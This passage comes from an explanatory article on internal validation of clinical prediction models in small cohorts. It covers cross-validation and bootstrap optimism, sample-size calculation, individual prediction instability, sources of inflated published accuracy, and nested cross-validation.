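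Some teams use the bootstrap instead. They refit the model to each bootstrap sample and measure how much better each refitted model does on its own sample than on the original cohort. They then subtract the average difference, an estimate of optimism, from the apparent performance. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, show that this correction can also fail when there are many predictors. One reason is that a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original patients, some of them several times, so the refitted models have a higher ratio of predictors to distinct patients than the original did. In the extreme case where the predictors have no real signal, Park and Lee calculate that about 29% of the optimism in the AUC remains after the correction. One common kind of bootstrap interval can miss the true value almost every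 time, and drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help.

One proposed method calculates intervals from a single fit of the model, adjusting its scores for overfitting. Most of the theory assumes normally distributed predictors or a penalised model, and it covers measures of error in the predicted risks, not the AUC.

### What repeated splitting gains

The most common advice for a small cohort is to repeat the split, and we can use the variance formula to estimate how much this helps. Suppose the team tests on random sets of 20 patients and the accuracy is about 80%. Each test then has a standard error of 8.9 points, so σ² is about 80. Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio suggested approximating τ as σ² times the share of patients in each test set, which here gives 16. If we ignore variation from training, the results are as follows.

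| Random splits | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 |
| 5 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 4.0 |

The first 20 splits halve the error, and the next 180 barely change it. The remaining error is four percentage points, the same as the binomial formula gives for 100 patients. Under this approximation, repeated splitting can make the estimate as precise as 100 test patients allow, but no more precise.

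Eve and colleagues found that repeated splitting can improve precision more than the approximation implies. They measured the gain as the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally precise result. In the table, the gain cannot exceed 5 because the whole cohort is only five times as large as one test set. In their simulations, 200 splits gave a gain of about 5 for ridge regression, a stable linear method, but 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that uses randomly generated features.

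The explanation is that models fitted to different splits don't always get the same patients wrong. If half the models misclassify a borderline patient, that patient contributes half an error to the average, instead of a whole error or none, and the average becomes less noisy. After K splits, Eve and colleagues estimate the gain as roughly

gain = K / (1 + (K − 1) × ω)

where ω is the share of patients in each test set multiplied by the correlation between two models' errors on the patients whom both held out. With a test share of 20% and perfectly correlated errors, 20 splits bring a gain of 4.2. With a correlation of 0.5, they bring 6.9. An analyst can calculate ω after three to five splits and stop early if it is high, although the estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 patients and doesn't work for the AUC.

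This result is consistent with repetition adding no patients, because only the noise from testing falls. Eve and colleagues subtract each model's true error before measuring the noise, which removes the variation in how good the models are. Another 100 patients might lead to a better or worse model, and reshuffling the first 100 cannot show by how much. The gains were also smaller in the smallest simulated datasets, where models and test patients depend on each other most, though going from 5 to 20 splits still helped.

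A paper that reports an accuracy of "80% ± 1%" over 50 repetitions of cross-validation may mislead readers, because the ± 1% describes only how much the result varies when the same patients are split differently. In a small cohort, the uncertainty that matters to a surgeon, which is how accurate the model will be for new patients, is still at least several percentage points.

### Comparing two models

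Researchers often use cross-validation to argue that a new model is better than an old one, or that a scan predicts an outcome better than a blood test. They test both models on the same folds and apply a paired t-test, which compares the average difference in performance with its spread across folds. If the folds are correlated, that spread is too small, and chance differences look significant.

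*Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) examined papers from journals with an impact factor of at least 15. Of 1,875 studies that compared models, 54% did not clearly report any test or confidence interval. Of the 210 studies in which the researchers could judge the handling of folds, 204 (97%) used tests that treat the folds as independent. That percentage was no lower in journals with stricter policies or in papers that shared their data and code.

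One study measured how often standard tests find a false difference between cross-validation results. It made two copies of a dataset, randomly scrambled the same percentage of outcomes in each, and ran the same algorithm on both. Neither copy has an advantage on average, so a valid test at the 5% level should find a difference no more than 5% of the time. Across 420 scenarios, each with 100 to 2,000 observations, the standard tests found a difference about 19% of the time after a single ten-fold cross-validation, and 77% of the time after 30 repetitions.

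Repeating cross-validation improves the estimate but makes a t-test between two models less reliable. Thirty repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation yield 300 differences, which the t-test treats as independent. In any given cohort, one model will do slightly better by luck. More repetitions lower the p-value for this small difference, which is real in the cohort but may not exist in the population.

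*Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, by Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues, reports the same pattern in three brain-imaging datasets. They fitted a logistic regression and made two altered models from it, one by adding a random vector to its weights and the other by subtracting the same vector. In the largest dataset, repeating cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the proportion of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. This proportion is not strictly a false-positive rate, because one of the two altered models may have been slightly better in a given comparison. Still, whether a difference is significant shouldn't depend so heavily on how many times the analyst shuffled the patients.

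The best-known way to account for correlation between folds is the corrected resampled t-test, which assumes that this correlation equals the share of patients in each test set. Jafrasteh and colleagues found that the test helped but that its results still depended on the numbers of folds and repetitions. In Zeng and colleagues' main simulations, it produced too many false positives in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten, but it performed well in an alternative set of simulations.

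Zeng and colleagues propose splitting the cohort into two halves, cross-validating both models within each half, and repeating this with new halves. Because the halves share no patients, the difference between their results shows how much the result varies between groups of patients, which ordinary cross-validation does not measure. The test kept false positives near 5% in almost all scenarios. For the surgical team, however, each half would contain only 50 patients and ten leaks, and the test would compare models fitted to even fewer.

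Repeated splitting is still useful for choosing between algorithms. Eve and colleagues found that the better algorithm ranked first more reliably with multiple splits than with a single split. At their sample sizes, though, adding splits did not make it easier to show that the difference was statistically significant.

### A model described as stable

*Lactate Dehydrogenase, Interleukin‐6, and 24 h Intra‐Abdominal Pressure Exhibit Early Predictive Value* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed for patients whose pancreatitis was due to very high levels of fat in the blood. The model uses two blood tests and the pressure inside the abdomen to predict acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. The cohort consisted of 111 patients in one emergency intensive care unit, 61 of whom developed ARDS.

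Five-fold cross-validation gave a mean AUC of 0.890, with individual folds between 0.800 and 0.950. The mean accuracy was 78.4%, and sensitivity ranged from 0.583 to 1.000. Zhu and colleagues attribute the variation to the small size of each fold, about 22 patients. They conclude that the model "is stable and does not exhibit substantial overfitting".

They are right about the cause of the variation. A fold of 22 patients contains about 12 with ARDS and 10 without. A sensitivity of 0.583 means the model detected 7 of 12 patients with ARDS, and detecting one more would add about eight percentage points. By the Hanley–McNeil approximation, an AUC of 0.89 in such a fold has a standard error of 0.07. Five independent AUCs with that standard error would typically span about 0.17, and the reported ones span 0.15, so the folds differ about as much as they would if all five models were equally good.

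That removes one reason to think the model is unstable, but it isn't evidence of stability. Folds this small would vary about as much if the true AUC were 0.83. For the whole cohort, the same approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.95 around the cross-validated AUC, and the binomial formula gives 71% to 86% for the accuracy. Both intervals are too narrow because they leave out variation from training. The interval reported in the article, 0.849 to 0.957, is for the apparent AUC of 0.907, not the cross-validated one.

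"Stable" could also mean that a different set of 111 patients would have produced much the same model. The fold AUCs can't show this, because two models may rank patients about equally well while using different predictors and giving the same patient quite different risks. Zhu and colleagues say that the model still needs external validation, but they have put a risk calculator online for the public.

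### How many patients are enough

For decades, the usual rule for sample size was ten patients with the outcome for every predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues, in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, explain that this rule comes mainly from simulations in the 1990s that focused on the estimated effects of predictors, not on the accuracy of predicted risks. In 2020 they replaced it with four calculations, each giving a sample size, and a study needs the largest of the four.

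The simplest of the four sample-size criteria is that the cohort must have enough patients to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points. This takes 246 patients if 20% have the outcome and 385 if half do. The second criterion limits the average error in the predicted risks, and the third limits the optimism in a measure of the model's fit. The fourth limits overfitting directly and often requires the most patients.

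This last calculation uses a shrinkage factor, S, by which one would have to multiply the model's weights to stop its predictions being too extreme. It corresponds closely to the calibration slope expected in new patients. The usual target is at least 0.9, which *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (2022) describes as overfitting of 10% or less. A standard estimate of S comes from the likelihood ratio statistic, LR, which measures how much better the model fits the cohort than the overall average risk does. Each useless parameter adds about 1 to LR by chance, so with p parameters the genuine share of the improvement is about

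S = (LR − p) / LR

LR also depends on the number of patients, n, and on the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome. With R² standing for the value expected in new patients,

LR = −n × ln(1 − R²/S)

Combining the two equations gives

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

For 20 parameters, S = 0.9 and R² = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(0.889) = −0.1178. Multiplying it by −0.1 gives 0.01178, and dividing 20 by that gives 1,698 patients. If 30% of them have the outcome, there are 25.5 patients with the outcome per parameter, far more than ten.

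The required sample size depends strongly on R², which the researchers have to guess before the study. The formula gives about 800 patients with R² = 0.2 and about 3,500 with R² = 0.05, so Riley and colleagues recommend a cautious guess. For a yes-or-no outcome, the Cox–Snell R² cannot reach 1. Its maximum is 0.63 when 20% of patients have the outcome and 0.33 when 5% do, so a value of 0.1 is not as low as it may seem.

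The number p counts every candidate parameter, including those that the procedure later drops. The surgical team considered three predictors, so with R² = 0.1 it would need 255 patients. Its 100 patients are enough for only one predictor. Penalties such as the lasso reduce overfitting but do not remove the need for a larger sample, since the procedure has to estimate the size of the penalty from the same small cohort. Riley and colleagues note that when a model looks excellent by luck, the estimated shrinkage tends to be too weak, even though such a model needs shrinkage most.

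The pancreatitis model had a much stronger signal. If we assume an R² of 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.75 for that cohort, 111 patients are enough for six parameters. Zhu and colleagues compared more than 30 characteristics between the two groups, entered six in the regression and kept three. They report a calibration slope of 0.846, which is below the 0.9 target and suggests the predicted risks are somewhat too extreme.

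Even six may be too many, because the formula can underestimate the sample size needed. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it by simulation in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, using ten predictors and an outcome that occurred in 5% to 20% of patients. In each setting, they found the smallest cohort in which the calibration slope averaged at least 0.9 and fell below 0.8 at most a fifth of the time. The formula gave a similar sample size at moderate AUCs, but its underestimate grew as the AUC rose and was large at 0.90. A likely reason is that strong predictors can almost completely separate the two outcome groups in a small cohort, which leads logistic regression to produce extreme weights. The formula is therefore least reliable for small studies that expect a high AUC, which is also where it gives the smallest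 sample sizes.

Few developers seem to do such calculations. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a 2023 systematic review, cites an earlier review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small.

### Unstable predictions for individual patients

Meeting the minimum produces an acceptable model on average, but the risk predicted for an individual patient can still vary a great deal between models with similar overall performance. Riley and Collins (2022), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated a population in which half the people have the outcome and only one of 11 candidate predictors matters. They drew 1,000 cohorts of 100 patients and fitted a lasso model to each. For one person with a true risk of 50%, the models' predictions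 ranged from 14% to 85%.

With 385 patients, the minimum for this example, calibration across the whole population was fairly stable, but predictions for individuals still varied widely. With 5,000 patients, the predicted risks for the same kind of person were within about ten points of the true risk.

A team with a single cohort can get an impression of this variation from the bootstrap:

1. Use the original model to predict a risk for every patient in the cohort.
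2. Draw a bootstrap sample of the same size and repeat the whole training procedure on it.
3. Use the new model to predict a risk for every patient in the original cohort.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.
5. For each patient, compare the range of the new predictions with the original one.

Riley and Collins compared a model's predictions with those of models refitted to bootstrap samples, using a trial database of 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. With the full database and seven predictors, the bootstrap predictions differed from the original ones by an average of 0.27 percentage points. With a random subset of 300 patients, of whom 21 died, the average difference was 3.2 points, but for a patient with an original predicted risk of 50%, the bootstrap predictions ranged from 10% to 80%.

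They also tried a sample of 752 patients, the minimum for seven predictors in this setting. For patients with an original risk of 40% under a lasso model, 95% of the bootstrap predictions lay between about 20% and 60%. A random forest fitted to the same patients was less stable, and an original risk of 10% could become anything from 0% to 50%. Yet the AUCs of the bootstrap lasso models ranged only from about 0.74 to 0.79. A model's AUC can therefore stay nearly the same across resamples while the predicted risks for individual patients change by 20 percentage points or more.

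How much this uncertainty matters depends on how close a patient's estimated risk is to the threshold for treatment. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. A logistic model estimates his risk at 5.1%, just above his threshold, but the average estimate from the bootstrap models is 4.7%, just below it. They recommend that developers quantify this uncertainty for every model, although they don't think doctors should present it to every patient by default. If 60% of a patient's bootstrap predictions fall below the threshold and 40% above it, the doctor may do better to seek more information than to act on the model's single estimate.

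## Why cross-validated results from small cohorts tend to be too high

Published cross-validated results tend to be higher in small cohorts than in large ones. Correctly run cross-validation should produce the opposite pattern, since more patients usually allow a better model. It also slightly understates a model's performance, because it tests models fitted to fewer patients than the final one. Its random error is large in a small cohort, but that error lowers the result about as often as it raises it, so published results from small cohorts should vary widely and be a little low on average.

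### Smaller studies report higher accuracy

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Reported accuracy tended to be lower in larger studies, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Sample size accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy, although the studies used data as different as brain scans, gene activity and eye movements. Among the 41 brain-imaging studies, the correlation was −0.64.

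Varoquaux saw a similar decline beyond autism research when he plotted results from several reviews of brain-imaging studies of conditions such as schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease.

Random error alone cannot produce this slope, but it can if people favour results that happen to be too high. Random errors are larger in small cohorts, so the results people favour there tend to be further above the true value. People can favour high results when a team builds its model, when it decides which analysis to report, and when authors and journals decide what to publish.

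### Choosing predictors before making the folds

Suppose the surgical team measures 1,000 blood markers in its 100 patients, 20 of whom had a leak, and that none of the markers has anything to do with leaks. For each marker, the team compares the average in patients with a leak with the average in the others. In units of the marker's standard deviation, the standard error of this difference is

√(1/20 + 1/80) = 0.25

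By chance, about ten of the 1,000 markers will differ by 0.64 standard deviations or more. The team selects those ten, splits the patients into five stratified folds, and cross-validates a model that uses the ten markers.

Each fold contains 4 patients with a leak and 16 without, so the difference in the whole cohort is exactly the average of the differences in the five folds. A marker that differs by 0.64 in the cohort therefore also differs by 0.64, on average, in the held-out patients. A model learns from four folds that the marker is higher in patients with a leak, and it is usually higher in those patients in the fifth fold too. If the team had chosen its markers from the four training folds alone, the average difference in the fifth would be zero.

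Vabalas and colleagues measured this optimism in simulated cohorts of 20 to 1,000 participants. They gave each participant 50 random features, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time in new people. One pipeline kept the ten features that differed most between the two groups and fitted a logistic regression. Another used a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups. They ran each analysis 50 times. In the procedure they call "K-fold CV", they selected features and tuned settings on the whole cohort before dividing it into ten folds. Accuracy estimated this way was far above 50% in the smallest cohorts and still above 50% with 1,000 participants.

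Vabalas and colleagues conclude that k-fold cross-validation is biased, but their simulation supports this only for the faulty version, which does not repeat selection and tuning inside each training part. When they did repeat these steps, accuracy did not differ significantly from 50% at 96.5% of the sample sizes.

Vabalas and colleagues also ran a simulation in which ten of the 50 features did carry information. The properly estimated accuracy rose with cohort size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 participants. When features were selected outside the folds, the estimate fell as the cohort grew, and it was often 100% with fewer than 60 participants. This error alone can therefore reproduce the slope in the autism literature. It also seems to have been common, as Vabalas and colleagues cite an earlier survey of brain-imaging research in which most studies selected features this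 way.

Cancer researchers had run into the same problem much earlier. Several groups had reported that two or three genes could classify tumour samples almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) reanalysed two of the datasets in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*. One had 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes, and the other had 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. With three genes chosen using all the samples, the leave-one-out error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the gene selection inside each of ten folds, the errors settled at about 15% and 5%.

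They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples at random, so that the labels no longer indicated which samples were tumour and which were normal. When they selected genes using all the samples before cross-validation, the leave-one-out error was still close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the selection within each fold, using only the training samples, the error was between 40% and 45%. Averaging over many random splits does not remove this bias if the genes were chosen using all the samples, as one of the earlier groups had done before testing its rule on 200 splits.

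### Which early steps do the damage

Some training steps other than selection do little harm when run on the whole dataset before it is split into folds. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran clean and faulty versions of the same five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 public datasets. Some faulty versions rescaled variables with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, or compressed them into fewer components. Neither step uses the outcome, and each raised the AUC by at most 0.001.

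Preprocessing steps that use the outcome are riskier. For example, researchers often replace a variable such as the referring clinic with the share of each clinic's patients who had the outcome. When Roth calculated those shares from all rows, including the held-out ones, the AUC rose by 0.021 on average. Selecting features before splitting the data added only 0.001 in datasets with few features. It added 0.018 in 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows, and up to 0.10 where there were about as many features as rows. Most of these datasets are not clinical, and half of them have more than 1,900 rows. A study with 60 patients and 10,000 genes is well outside that range, so the older gene-expression results are a better guide to it.

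When the outcome is rare in a small cohort, analysts often balance the two groups by copying the records of patients with the outcome, or by creating artificial patients whose values lie between those of real ones. Doing this before making the folds is another mistake, because it puts copies of held-out patients in the training sets. In Roth's experiments, copying raised the AUC by an average of 0.21 with 100 rows and 0.07 with 2,000.

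### Reporting the score that chose the settings

Most algorithms have settings that the analyst must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Analysts often cross-validate the model with each candidate setting and keep the one with the lowest error. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but it is a mistake to report that lowest error as the model's performance, because it is partly due to chance in these particular patients.

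If k settings are equally good, and their estimated errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance that the lowest estimate is below the true error is

1 − (1/2)^k

For five settings this is already 97%.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on simulated cohorts of 40 patients, each with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to the outcome. Their SVM pipeline selected genes afresh in every training set, so tuning was the only step that used the held-out patients. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 41.7%, although the true error was 50%. The average was 37.8% for shrunken centroids, a method whose main setting controls how many genes the model uses. For each method, the estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the cohorts.

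Vabalas and colleagues found a much smaller effect of tuning. With feature selection inside the folds and tuning outside them, their SVM scored significantly above chance at 56% of the sample sizes, and their logistic regression at only 2%. The two papers are compatible because the optimism depends on how much the settings change the predictions. Widening the range of settings raised the SVM's apparent accuracy but did not change logistic regression's.

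The number of passes a neural network makes through its training data is an influential setting that is easy to overlook. Developers often stop training when performance on held-out data is at its best. If that held-out data is the test fold, they have tuned the model on it. Roth found that stopping this way raised the AUC in 76% of datasets, by 0.008 on average.

### Reporting the best of many analyses

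Choosing the best of several analyses can produce an optimistic result even if none of them has leakage. Suppose a cohort has 100 patients, half of them with the outcome, and a team tries 20 pipelines that differ in how they clean the data, select predictors and fit the model. Every pipeline has a true accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance. By the binomial formula, each measured accuracy has a standard error of five percentage points. If the 20 scores are independent and approximately normal, the highest will be on average 1.87 standard errors above 50%, or about 59%. The chance that at least one pipeline classifies 60 or more patients correctly is about 44%.

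The same calculation for other cohorts and numbers of pipelines gives these average scores for the best one:

| Patients | Best of 5 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 63% | 68% |
| 100 | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 400 | 53% | 55% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 53% | 54% |

The best pipeline's measured accuracy falls as the cohort grows, just as in the published studies, even though none of the pipelines predicts better than chance and none of the individual estimates is biased. Picking the best result also overstates the accuracy of models that do work. If all 20 pipelines have a true accuracy of 75%, the best will score about 83% in a cohort of 100 patients.

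The calculation assumes independent errors, but real pipelines are tested on the same patients and tend to misclassify the same ones. If the errors of any two pipelines have correlation ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the best of 20 useless pipelines scores about 55% instead of 59%. However, the five-point standard error leaves out variation from training, so the spread among real pipelines can be larger than assumed.

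Varoquaux tried this on real brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places. He swapped the two labels in every second session so that the scans could no longer predict them, then ran almost 50 standard pipelines. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the highest was 57%, and with four it was 71%. The choice of pipeline accounts for only part of the 71%, since the average score also varied from one subset of sessions to another. Scans of the same person resemble each other, so a hundred of them contain less information than scans of a hundred people.

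Choosing the best pipeline can also bring a real improvement. Roth tried to separate this from luck by comparing the choice of model configuration with the choice of random seed, which only sets the starting point of an algorithm's random steps. Choosing the best of ten configurations on the test data raised the AUC by 0.083 with 100 rows and by 0.039 with 10,000. Choosing the best of ten seeds raised it by 0.105 with 100 rows and by 0.005 with 10,000. A lucky seed brings no lasting benefit, so the gain from choosing configurations is probably almost all luck in small datasets and mostly real in large ones. The exact size of the seed effect is uncertain. In another of Roth's experiments, the best of ten seeds added only 0.016 for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gave identical results with every seed.

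Analysts also choose which performance measure to use. Roth compared logistic regression with random forests on 100 datasets using six common measures, including accuracy and the AUC. On 31 of the datasets, the better method depended on the measure.

### Which studies reach print

The arithmetic is the same if 20 teams each try one pipeline and only the team with the best result publishes, even if every team's own analysis is sound.

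A milder filter also has a large effect on results from small cohorts. Suppose many teams study a model with a true accuracy of 60%, in cohorts where half the patients have the outcome, and publish only if the result is significantly better than chance at the one-sided 5% level. With 50 patients, a team needs at least 32 correct predictions to publish. About a third of the teams will reach that number, and their average accuracy will be 67.5%. With 400 patients, 217 correct predictions are enough, so almost every team publishes and the average published accuracy stays at 60%.

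Varoquaux argues that selective publication, together with the large errors of small studies, could explain why reported accuracy declines as sample size increases. He adds that investigators and reviewers are more likely to publish results that agree with their theories. His data do not measure the strength of this effect, and a survey of published papers could not do so because it omits unpublished studies. Selective publication is a plausible cause of the decline, but the evidence for it here is weaker than the evidence for selection outside the cross-validation folds.

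### Are larger cohorts simply harder?

Large cohorts often combine several hospitals, scanners and stages of disease. A small study may recruit only clear-cut cases and scan them all on one machine. This makes prediction easier, so the study's high accuracy may be correct for patients like those it recruited.

Varoquaux takes this explanation seriously but notes that very few studies have compared large mixed cohorts with small uniform ones using the same pipeline. One such comparison found that combining data from several sites improved the prediction of autism, even though autism is highly varied. This result is the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though a single study cannot settle the question.

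A better test holds the mix of cases constant and changes only the number. Roth did this by drawing random subsets of 50 to 2,000 rows from the same 239 datasets. A random subset is about as varied as its source dataset, yet the gain from taking the best of ten configurations was 0.115 with 50 rows and 0.053 with 2,000. The simulations by Vabalas and colleagues also kept the population the same at every sample size. Faulty selection can therefore produce the slope without any difference in heterogeneity. It is not known how much faulty selection and heterogeneity each contribute to the published figures.

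Under either explanation, a surgeon cannot safely rely on the small study's figure. The model will do worse even in patients like those in the study if leakage or luck raised the figure, and worse in the hospital's more varied patients if uniform recruitment did.

### Nested cross-validation

The remedy for selection and tuning outside the folds is to treat both as part of the training procedure and repeat them every time. If the surgical team wants to choose among 20 settings, nested cross-validation works as follows:

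1. Set aside one outer fold of 20 patients.
2. Divide the other 80 into five inner folds. For each setting, select markers and fit a model on four inner folds, test it on the fifth, and rotate.
3. Keep the setting with the best average result, then select markers and fit a model with it on all 80 patients.
4. Test this model on the 20 patients set aside in step 1.
5. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the five results.
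6. Apply steps 2 and 3 to all 100 patients to get the final model.

The inner scores serve only to choose settings, and the outer scores only to estimate performance. Different outer folds may lead to different settings and markers, which is acceptable because the result describes the whole procedure. Ambroise and McLachlan expected two rounds of gene selection to share only a few genes. If a team sees so little overlap, its list of markers is unstable.

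In Varma and Simon's simulations, nested cross-validation removed the optimistic bias. When the genes were uninformative, it estimated the error of the shrunken centroids method at 54.2%, when the true error was 50%. When some genes were informative, it estimated the SVM's error at 35.3%, when the true error was 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute both gaps to training on 39 patients instead of 40. The smaller training set cannot explain the first gap, because a model built on uninformative genes is wrong half the time however many patients it is trained on. A likelier reason is that their outer loop left out one patient at a time. Removing a patient shifts the average of that patient's group slightly away from the patient, which makes a wrong prediction more likely.

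The number of models to fit, in a formula given by Baygin and colleagues, is

outer folds × (inner folds × settings + 1)

For the surgical team, this means fitting 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 models, plus 101 for the final model. Wilimitis and Walsh questioned whether the effort is worthwhile in *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (2023). They predicted hospital deaths from the records of 41,121 intensive care visits. Nested cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.818 to 0.821 for simpler versions, and all of them slightly underestimated the AUC on visits kept out of the cross-validation entirely. Computing time for the nested version rose with the square of the number of folds.

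Wilimitis and Walsh's logistic regression used ten features and a short list of settings, so nesting had little optimism to remove. They recommend nesting when there are many features relative to patients or many algorithms to compare. Computing time is also less of an obstacle in small cohorts, because a computer can fit 505 logistic regressions to 80 patients in seconds. The small size of the inner folds is a more serious drawback. Each model is fitted to 64 patients and tested on 16, of whom about three had a leak, so the choice of setting is partly random and the final estimate varies more.

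Nested cross-validation accounts only for choices written into the procedure. If the team runs it separately for 20 algorithms and reports the best result, that result will again tend to be too high. The team could avoid this by choosing the algorithm in the inner loop. But the inner loop can't include decisions people make after seeing the results, such as changing the definition of a leak or excluding three patients who don't fit the pattern. Nesting also doesn't help if records from one patient appear in several folds.

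### Bootstrap corrections

The bootstrap correction, which the biostatistician Frank Harrell popularised for clinical prediction models, subtracts an estimate of optimism from the apparent performance and needs no held-out patients. Suppose the apparent AUC is 0.88, and models refitted to bootstrap samples average 0.90 on their own samples and 0.82 on the original cohort. The optimism is then 0.08, and the corrected AUC is 0.80. The method relies on a bootstrap sample relating to the cohort roughly as the cohort relates to the population. As with cross-validation, the correction accounts for selection and tuning only if the team repeats them on every bootstrap sample.

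Bootstrap optimism correction tests each refitted model on the original cohort, even though most of those patients were used to fit it. This overlap does little harm when there are only a few predictors, but with thousands, the models can fit the patients they share with the cohort almost perfectly, and the correction is too small.

The .632+ method, which Efron and Tibshirani proposed in 1997, tests each patient only with models whose bootstrap samples left that patient out. This error, called B1, tends to be too high, because each model has learned from only about 63 different patients out of 100. The method therefore averages it with the apparent error, AE, which is too low:

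estimate = (1 − w) × AE + w × B1

w = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368 × r)

r = (B1 − AE) / (γ − AE)

Here γ is the error the model would have if the outcomes were unrelated to the predictors, and r measures overfitting on a scale from 0 to 1. When r is 0, w is 0.632, the fixed weight in the older .632 method. It rises with r and reaches 1 when overfitting is complete, at which point the apparent error has no weight in the estimate.

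Suppose a model makes no mistakes in its own cohort, its error on patients left out of the bootstrap samples (B1) is 30%, and the error expected if predictors and outcomes were unrelated (γ) is 50%. The relative overfitting rate r is then 0.6, and the weight w given to B1 is 0.81. The .632+ method estimates the error at 24%, compared with 19% under the older .632 method. If the model again makes no mistakes in its own cohort but the predictors are useless and B1 is 50%, the .632 method gives 32% and .632+ gives the correct 50%.

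Neither .632+ nor ten-fold cross-validation is clearly better. On the colon data, Ambroise and McLachlan found that .632+ was more biased than ten-fold cross-validation but had a slightly smaller typical error. In *Prediction error estimation*, Molinaro, Simon and Pfeiffer (2005) found both to be among the methods with the smallest typical error when features were selected from thousands of candidates, but warned that .632+ is quite biased in small samples with a strong signal.

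Dubray-Vautrin, Gravrand and colleagues (2025), in *Internal validation strategy for high dimensional prognosis model*, ran a more recent comparison. They simulated patients with head and neck cancer, each with four clinical characteristics and the activity of 15,000 genes, of which 200 affected the risk of relapse or death. They fitted penalised regressions to cohorts of 50 to 1,000 patients, 100 times for each size, and checked the results in 1,000 separate simulated patients. The average AUCs at three years were as follows, using the lasso-like penalty for the internal methods:

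| Method | 100 patients | 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Single split, 70% for training | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| "Conventional bootstrap" | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| .632+ bootstrap | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Nested cross-validation | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Separate patients | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The figure of 0.82 for the bootstrap comes from testing each bootstrap model on the whole original cohort, where most of the patients were already in its training set. The study's "conventional bootstrap" averages these results without subtracting any optimism, so the figure doesn't evaluate Harrell's correction, which does subtract it.

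Dubray-Vautrin and colleagues recommend k-fold or nested cross-validation, but tuning may have made their ordinary five-fold results slightly too high. They set the penalty strength using the full cohort before making the folds. With 50 patients, five-fold cross-validation gave average AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57 for two of the penalties, while nested cross-validation gave 0.48 and 0.50.

With 100 patients, most of the methods correctly show that the model is useless. A model with the true weights would have had an AUC of 0.82, but 100 patients are too few to find 200 relevant genes among 15,000, even with better validation.

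### Rerunning the analysis on shuffled outcomes

A team can check for leakage as Ambroise and McLachlan did with the colon samples, by assigning the outcomes to patients at random, rerunning everything from the first selection step onwards, and repeating this many times. Without leakage, the average AUC should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.7, information about held-out patients is reaching the models.

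The same test can account for a search among pipelines if the team repeats the whole search on each shuffled dataset. In the example of 20 useless pipelines, the best scores would average about 59%, so the team would see that its own 60% is unremarkable.

Shuffling cannot detect when a predictor is a consequence of the outcome, such as an antibiotic that doctors gave because they had found a leak. Shuffling breaks the link between the two, so the test looks clean even though the original result is far too good. Someone who knows the ward has to notice that the antibiotic came after the diagnosis.

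### Pretrained models that need no tuning

Some newer models avoid tuning. TabPFN, developed by Noah Hollmann, Frank Hutter and colleagues, is a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it the training patients' records and outcomes together with new patients' records, and it returns predictions without further adjusting its weights. Its successors work similarly.

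If a team runs a model once with its default settings, choosing the best-scoring settings can't have inflated the result. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of chemicals from their structure, makes a similar point: selection bias may be absent or negligible if nobody selects among models, or only among a few stable ones. Ordinary cross-validation is then enough, and nested cross-validation would add nothing.

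The other causes of inflated results remain. A team with 10,000 genes may still use the whole cohort to pick the most promising 200 before giving them to the model. It may try several pretrained models, or compare one with twenty other pipelines, and report whichever performs best. Journals may prefer studies in which the model did well, and with 100 test patients the standard error is still four or five percentage points, so some models will do well by chance.

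Some pretrained models were trained on real public datasets as well as artificial ones. If a team cross-validates such a model on one of those public datasets, the model's training data may already have included the held-out patients and their outcomes.

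## Holding out patients, hospitals or time periods

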